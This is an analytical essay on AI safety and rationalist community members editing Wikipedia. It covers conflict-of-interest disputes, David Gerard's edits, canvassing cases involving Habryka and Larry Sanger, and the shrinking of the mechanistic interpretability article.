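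People and organizations that dislike their Wikipedia articles can make things worse by trying to take control of them. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline notes that journalists have embarrassed companies several times by exposing their conflict-of-interest editing.

One commenter on the 2021 post argued that a hostile takeover of an article is worse than deletion, because deletion only undoes the writer's work, while a hostile article reaches all the readers who made Wikipedia attractive. The commenter's example was the article on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. It had little on how cryonics works and a lot on the bankruptcies of cryonics companies. The commenter accepted that the claims were mostly true, but said that only two or three companies had failed, all decades ago, and that cryonics organisations had since changed their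 structure to prevent further failures. Other editors had blocked attempts to add this. The commenter clearly sympathises with cryonics, and those editors might tell the story differently. As with the Kremer biography, the complaint is about which facts the article includes, but here the subject's opponents are choosing them.

Suppose a fair article would do a small AI safety institute some good, and a hostile one would do it five times as much harm. Creating the article then benefits the institute on average only if the chance of hostile editors taking it over is below one in six. The chance is probably far lower for most institutes, but could be higher for a famous organisation with determined critics. The volunteer who creates the article takes this risk on the institute's behalf.

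The longest account of such a dispute is a 2024 investigation of Gerard's editing by the writer TracingWoodgrains, who admits to having strong opinions and not being disinterested. Gerard declined to comment, saying it would not be a productive use of his time. He had been an administrator since 2004 and made more than 200,000 edits. He had also become a persistent critic of LessWrong on other sites, and later took part in the dispute over Wikipedia's article on mechanistic interpretability.

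According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard became the most frequent editor of the LessWrong article after July 2014. He defended a separate section on Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. In 2015 he removed a large block of favourable text, saying that an article should not read like publicity. In 2018 he removed news of the site's redesign because it lacked reliable sources.

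The most serious allegation concerns neoreaction, a far-right anti-democratic movement. Gerard expanded the article's material linking neoreaction to LessWrong. He added a survey in which fewer than 2% of the forum's members identified as neoreactionaries, but later deleted it. He also cited an essay about a friend's book that he had helped research and edit. In 2019 another editor removed the section, arguing that its sources had taken their claims from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki, a sceptical wiki that Gerard also edited heavily. Gerard asked for proof and sought support on a noticeboard about fringe theories, and the section stayed.

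Gerard's stated reasons rest on Wikipedia's rules. When editors questioned the section on neoreaction, he asked what was in the reliable sources. He held that if something is not in a reliable source, "the real world didn't care". He also denied that he and the movement's supporters were equally biased, arguing that opposing a fringe movement is different from advocating one. These arguments have some merit, because Wikipedia's neutrality policy does not require equal treatment of a movement and its critics, and LessWrong users writing about LessWrong had an obvious interest in how it was described. In 2018, when editors discussed listing LessWrong among effective altruist organisations, Gerard thought it deserved a mention but still wanted a reliable source first. One reader of the investigation thought it understated the links between LessWrong and neoreaction.

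Gerard's position was much weaker on the biography of Scott Alexander, a popular blogger in the rationalist community. TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard became the biography's most active editor in June 2020, when the *New York Times* was preparing an article about Alexander. After the newspaper published the article in February 2021, Gerard wrote on another site that he had sent the reporter a lot of material. On Wikipedia, he opposed adding several published criticisms of the article, arguing that none came from reliable sources.

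Other editors pointed to a rule that people in a significant dispute with someone, on Wikipedia or elsewhere, should not edit that person's biography. Gerard called the accusation bizarre and asked to see edits on Wikipedia itself that showed a conflict, although the rule also covers disputes elsewhere. Some editors defended him or thought a ban unnecessary, but the community eventually voted to ban him from editing about Alexander. The ban apparently kept him away from the LessWrong article as well. He remained an administrator and kept removing sources he considered unreliable from other articles.

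The ban shows that Wikipedia's editors can deal with a hostile editor, even a powerful one. But it came roughly seven years after Gerard began working on the LessWrong article, and only after he had publicly described his contacts with a reporter. An organisation with fewer supporters watching its article might have waited longer for a similar ban.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales once gave another editor advice that would have prevented much of this. TracingWoodgrains quotes him as saying that a conflict with a person is reason enough to step away from the article, even if the editor's criticisms are right, and that people who feel too strongly about a topic should leave it to others. This advice also applies to editors who admire a movement.

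Staying away does not keep a notable subject off Wikipedia, however, because anyone can create the article, including a critic. Avoiding an existing article may also leave it to the people who dislike its subject most. The danger is therefore mainly a reason not to rush to create articles about people and small organisations. It matters much less for technical methods, which have no reputation to lose. If an article already exists, its subject can still ask for corrections on the talk page.

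### Writing for a specialised wiki

The EA Forum launched its own wiki in 2021. Meissner and Stafforini compared it with Wikipedia in their post and saw no decisive reason to prefer either.

The forum's wiki can cover subjects too obscure for Wikipedia's notability rule, a considerable advantage in AI safety. It is also friendlier, and Meissner and Stafforini guessed that edit wars were at least ten times less likely there. Early contributors to a new wiki can shape its articles, and their work may help the whole project succeed.

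The main disadvantage of writing for the forum's wiki instead is that Wikipedia has far more readers, and they are more likely to regard it as an authority. Meissner and Stafforini also expected people to read the forum's wiki more sceptically because of its connection with a movement. That makes persuasion harder, but it is fairer to readers, who can see where the information comes from and allow for it. The articles can still be one-sided, and they may be corrected less often because fewer critics will bother to edit them.

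Meissner and Stafforini suggested that beginners could practise on the forum's wiki before moving to Wikipedia. Practising there would teach them to write clearly and work with other editors, but they might also learn to cite forum posts and assume that readers share their concerns, habits that would get them into trouble on Wikipedia.

Many people could use both Wikipedia and a specialised wiki. A researcher could use the specialised wiki to publish a full account of a new method for testing AI models, including preprints and informal debate, and add to Wikipedia only the parts that independent sources support. If another editor removed those parts from Wikipedia, the full account would still be available.

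## Where the two sides part, and what the disputed articles show

Supporters and critics of editing Wikipedia on AI risk agree on a good deal. Meissner and Stafforini told their readers not to advocate, Naik still thinks some kinds of editing are safe, and nobody on either side defends hidden payment. They disagree about whether people who work in AI safety have a conflict of interest about the whole field, and whether asking readers of a forum such as LessWrong to edit counts as canvassing. Wikipedia's rules can be read either way on both questions, so it helps to look at what happened to particular articles.

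### Does working in a field make someone a conflicted author?

Joshua Clymer wrote Wikipedia's article on AI safety in November 2022, under a real name. In July 2023 another editor tagged the article over Clymer's possible ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had recently published a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Clymer replied on the talk page that nobody had paid for the article, and disclosed a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Other editors thought the text was neutral but said authors should disclose such ties earlier. A notice about the matter was then added to the talk page.

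The terms of use required Clymer to mention the fellowship only if Open Philanthropy had asked for a Wikipedia article, but the conflict of interest guideline is stricter. The editors who found nothing wrong with the text still wanted to know about the connection, so they evidently saw disclosure as a duty regardless of the quality of the writing.

People who favour a relaxed reading of the conflict-of-interest rule can point out that Wikipedia had no article on AI safety until someone close to the field wrote one, and that the article turned out to be neutral. Those who favour a strict reading can answer that the author's connection to the field went undeclared for eight months. Clymer used a real name, which made the connection easy to find. An author with the same background and an invented username might never have been asked about it, so the rule burdens mostly people who are already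 fairly open.

The editors' favourable verdict on the text has some value, but they knew who had written the article and were mostly judging what was on the page. It is harder to notice that the author left out a critic, or to judge whether a section on extinction is twice as long as it should be.

The strict reading gets some support from people in the field who say they hope Wikipedia articles will bring them credibility. In August 2025, two authors signing as Jo and Noah wrote on LessWrong that having a Wikipedia article about one's field makes one more credible to outsiders. Their example was AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. They thought that someone who says they work on it may make a poor impression if the only pages about it are on LessWrong and arXiv, a preprint site. A researcher who stands to gain credibility from an article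 has a personal reason to want it to exist and to make the field look settled. Physicists have the same incentive in principle, but physics is already accepted as a real subject, so one more article does little for them.

One reply to the same post shows why Wikipedia would be worse off without such people. Jo and Noah had suggested agent foundations, roughly the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. A researcher in the area objected that the field did not really exist yet. The researcher had considered writing a review article but gave up because too few people meant the same thing by the term. Any Wikipedia article would just be one person's opinion of what the field ought to be. An outsider working from papers on agent foundations might easily have missed this.

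Much also depends on whether other editors check the work. An active Wikipedia editor, writing in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, thinks the most popular articles are in good shape but that "second-tier" ones do not consistently get enough attention. The editor had recently repaired bias and disinformation in articles on several subjects, including AI regulation. These problems may have come from industry as easily as from safety advocates, but they suggest that an author with a stake in a less popular article can't count on an independent editor to catch a one-sided passage.

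A blind comparison could settle most of this disagreement. Researchers could collect passages from the same set of articles, half written by people who work in AI safety and half by editors with similar Wikipedia experience and no ties to the field. They would remove the names and ask reviewers to check each passage against the best independent sources, counting the important criticisms it omits and the favourable claims it overstates. If people in the field left out twice as many criticisms, editors would have good reason to treat a job in the field as a conflict of interest. If the two groups did about equally well, it would be enough to ask people in the field to disclose their jobs and let them edit. Some editors would still object, because under the guideline a conflict depends on a person's position, however good their work is. But they would have to explain why the same objection doesn't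 apply to physicists who edit physics articles.

### Is a public call for editors a form of canvassing?

Closed Limelike Curves had appealed to LessWrong readers to edit Wikipedia before Jo and Noah did. In *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform*, they argued that people can't reach as many readers anywhere else with so few barriers, and complained that after 15 years the community still hadn't written even "a couple good Wikipedia articles". The post linked to a Discord chat server for discussing edits. One commenter appreciated the intention but urged considerable care.

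Jo and Noah's appeal had more serious consequences. They had written Wikipedia's first article on mechanistic interpretability, an early version of which was online by late May 2025. In August they told LessWrong readers how easy it had been, listed other subjects whose articles were missing or very short, and suggested that an afternoon of editing could have a surprisingly large effect. They regarded Wikipedia as a place where journalists, policy staff and students first meet a subject, so they saw filling its gaps as a low-effort way to build the field. A Wikipedia reviewer of new pages had approved their article a couple of days before they posted, and it had then become a top result on Google.

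A commenter called gjm noticed that the post promised advice on staying within Wikipedia's rules but gave very little. gjm argued that if many readers tried to make Wikipedia say more about AI alignment, or nicer things about LessWrong, some would break the rules meant to limit editing by interested parties. Others might appear to break them even if they hadn't, and the effort could backfire. The authors revised their introduction and thanked gjm, who thought the post should still link to the rules on conflicts of interest, notability and reliable sources.

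By 14 August, David Gerard, a long-standing critic of LessWrong, had cited the post on the article's talk page, in a thread headed "Bad sourcing, COI editing". The researcher Aryaman Arora was affected most. He believed he had written most of the article's text, and he had begun before the appeal. Under the username AryamanA, he had also explained how networks can pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, in a separate draft called *Mechanistic interpretability* that was already on the site in July. Editors were removing some of his contributions, partly because they cited arXiv papers. He objected that other researchers used and cited these papers heavily, and wondered whether the LessWrong comments had hardened attitudes against the article. He said he would rather write something of his own elsewhere than be dragged into the mess.

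The editors had some grounds for complaint about the text. The August version of *Mechanistic interpretability* had about 2,000 words and more than 50 references, over 20 of them to arXiv preprints, which are weak sources by Wikipedia's standards. It described one early paper twice in consecutive sentences, and it included a line about a startup called Goodfire that explained nothing about the subject.

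But a preprint often has a published version. The August version of Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability* cited the arXiv copy of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which had appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2017. By January 2026, the article had shrunk to roughly 200 words and eight references, none of them to arXiv. Two of the eight were papers the August version had cited as preprints, now listed under the conference or workshop where they had appeared. An editor who wanted to keep more of the text could have replaced several other preprint citations in the same way.

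The cuts also went further than the rule on preprints required. The August version had a long explanation of sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's tangled internal signals into simpler ones that people can understand. The whole explanation was gone by January, even though its sources included a peer-reviewed conference paper. Editors could argue that Wikipedia prefers independent overviews to papers by a method's developers, but *The Economist* had covered the technique in July 2024, so an independent source was available.

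Some of the material has since returned. By September 2026 the article had 16 references and short passages on sparse autoencoders and on circuits, the chains of features that lead a model to a particular answer. Its sources now include the *Economist* article, a 2026 survey in a computing journal and a paper that Arora co-wrote. They even include an arXiv review and a report by the AI company Anthropic, which suggests that editors don't apply the sourcing rules mechanically. The article is still far shorter than Arora's version, but a newcomer would probably find it easier to read.

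The post shifted the dispute from sources to motives. Arora's preprints would have been open to challenge anyway, but the post made it easier to present them as part of a campaign. The appeal counted against him even though he hadn't answered it.

#### The "Rationalist community" article

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a narrower and much angrier appeal in 2025. He asked on the forum whether a reasonable Wikipedia editor could turn the article on the rationalist community "into something normal", and declined to edit it himself because he had a conflict of interest. He blamed the article's state on a crowd from RationalWiki and called several passages inane. He also pointed readers to old talk-page discussions of the LessWrong article for the relevant policies and some good sources.

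According to a LessWrong commenter, editors who opposed changes to the article called this canvassing and used that as a reason to revert recent attempts at improvement. Habryka replied that he had expressed no specific opinion on how to edit the article. He accepted that someone might accuse him of vote-stacking (inviting people because of their likely views), but thought the argument was weak. He said people have to learn about an article's problems somehow, and a public post was closer to the spirit of the rule than anything else he expected to work. He thought TracingWoodgrains's investigation of Gerard had just led to improvements in several articles. He also thought his accusers were not acting in good faith and would otherwise have found another excuse.

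His first point isn't convincing. He didn't supply replacement wording, but anyone who read the post knew which passages he wanted changed and what he thought of them. Under the canvassing guideline, the post was open and appeared in one place, but its wording was not neutral and its audience was largely people the article describes. His point about openness is stronger. The Techdirt writer explains the rule by saying that outside invitations select who takes part and hide what is going on from other editors. Anyone could read Habryka's post, including the editors who objected to it, whereas a private message or a chat server would have been much harder to check.

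In June 2025, Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* described rationalists, without attribution, as avoiding "emotionality, or political correctness". The footnote quoted the writer Tara Isabella Burton saying something similar, so the claim had a basis, but the editors had presented her interpretation as fact. The current article attributes the idea to Burton and adds that rationalists reject the ideal of an emotionless thinker.

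A commenter on Habryka's post also questioned the article's account of how the community began. The June version listed Slate Star Codex among the blogs on which the community emerged in the 2000s, although that blog started in 2013. The current version gives the right date. Another passage Habryka disliked, on ideas that rationalists consider too dangerous to spread, survives almost word for word, and editors have added a religious scholar's suggestion that the movement is a cult. The article is now more carefully written but not much more favorable to the community. The two versions don't show whether Habryka's appeal helped, did nothing or delayed the corrections.

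A safer way to fix the date would have been for Habryka or anyone else from LessWrong to request a correction on the talk page, with a source for the year 2013. One commenter suggested that LessWrong users draft a short list of factual errors together, with references, and post it there. Another user was considering a similar approach, worried that other editors would trace direct edits back to LessWrong and revert them. Opponents can easily dismiss a complaint that an article is inane, but they would find it hard to defend a wrong date once shown the right one. A talk page request would have done less about the article's tone, Habryka's main complaint.

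#### The ban on Larry Sanger

Wikipedia's editors can respond to outside recruitment much more severely than this. In June 2026, the site's co-founder Larry Sanger was banned for "canvassing". He had proposed a WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, which would mostly have promoted right-leaning perspectives, and while editors were debating whether to allow it, he posted a link to the debate to his roughly 90,000 followers on X. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* quotes the post as saying, "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor." When a follower asked about joining the movement, Sanger replied that the "playground moms who rule Wikipedia" might block him if he answered.

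The original post was worded more neutrally than Habryka's, but it sent a large, sympathetic audience to a discussion that was still open, where new arrivals could affect the outcome within hours. Recruitment does the most damage when a decision is pending. Habryka had sent people to an article, and Jo and Noah had mostly sent them to subjects with little or no article.

Canvassing was only part of the case against Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the administrator who closed the discussion on 22 June. The administrator found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia", and noted that many editors also saw his actions as calls for outing (exposing anonymous editors' identities). A topic ban and a partial block both had significant support, but not enough for a consensus.

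Editors kept arguing about the ban in the comments on that report. Randy Kryn thought a reprimand and a short ban for canvassing would have been enough, and that editors had punished Sanger for what he might do in future. Another editor, Thebiguglyalien, had voted for an indefinite ban instead of a warning because Sanger was making credible threats to endanger Wikipedia and individual editors. This suggests canvassing alone might have brought a lighter penalty, especially for someone who stopped when warned.

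Sanger told 404 Media that a mob had ousted him without formal charges, a designated prosecutor or any separation between prosecutor and judge. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he also accused a small clique of ideologically motivated bullies of capturing the site. He is right that a ban discussion looks little like a trial. But that informality is also a reason for the rule he broke, because a discussion is especially easy to pack with outsiders when its participants are also the judges.

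Asking on the talk page of Wikipedia's canvassing guideline could settle part of the disagreement about public appeals. The question is whether the guideline covers a general appeal for editors, posted publicly on a forum whose members share a point of view, when no discussion is under way. A clear answer would help both sides, even if the guideline does cover such appeals.

Edit histories could help show whether such appeals do harm. After each appeal, a researcher could look for new accounts editing articles on the subjects it mentioned and record what they did. If most of them added well-sourced explanations to several articles, the appeal worked like an ordinary editing workshop. If they mainly joined disputes on the same side, the critics would be right about the appeal's effects, even if the organiser had worded it politely.

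### The edits that nobody argued about

All these cases are on record because somebody objected. When a researcher adds a clear paragraph on AI safety and nobody minds, there is no talk-page thread, angry forum post or newspaper article. Ten known disputes could come from 20 people who edited, half of whom ran into trouble, or from 2,000, of whom only one in 200 did.

Promotion that nobody notices leaves no dispute behind either. If an employee of an AI safety organisation wrote a flattering article under an invented name and was never caught, the article would look as uneventful as the good paragraph. Counting the missing cases could therefore make editing look safer or more harmful than it does from the known ones alone.

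The known disputes are not fully independent. Gerard was involved in both the mechanistic interpretability dispute and the long fight over the LessWrong article, so some of the hostility may come from one unusually persistent editor. Much of the detail about the LessWrong disputes comes from people on LessWrong, who had reason to remember the reverts as unfair.

The trial with Spanish cities avoided the problem because its researchers chose the articles in advance and followed all of their additions, including those that nobody challenged. A researcher could do something similar for AI risk without a new trial. They could take the AI pages that WikiProject Effective Altruism tagged, identify the editors who have declared a tie to the field, and follow a random sample of those editors' changes for a year. They would then count how many changes survived, how many drew complaints and how many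 needed correction by other editors. That would give the first real estimate of how often such editing goes wrong, though only for editors who declare their ties.
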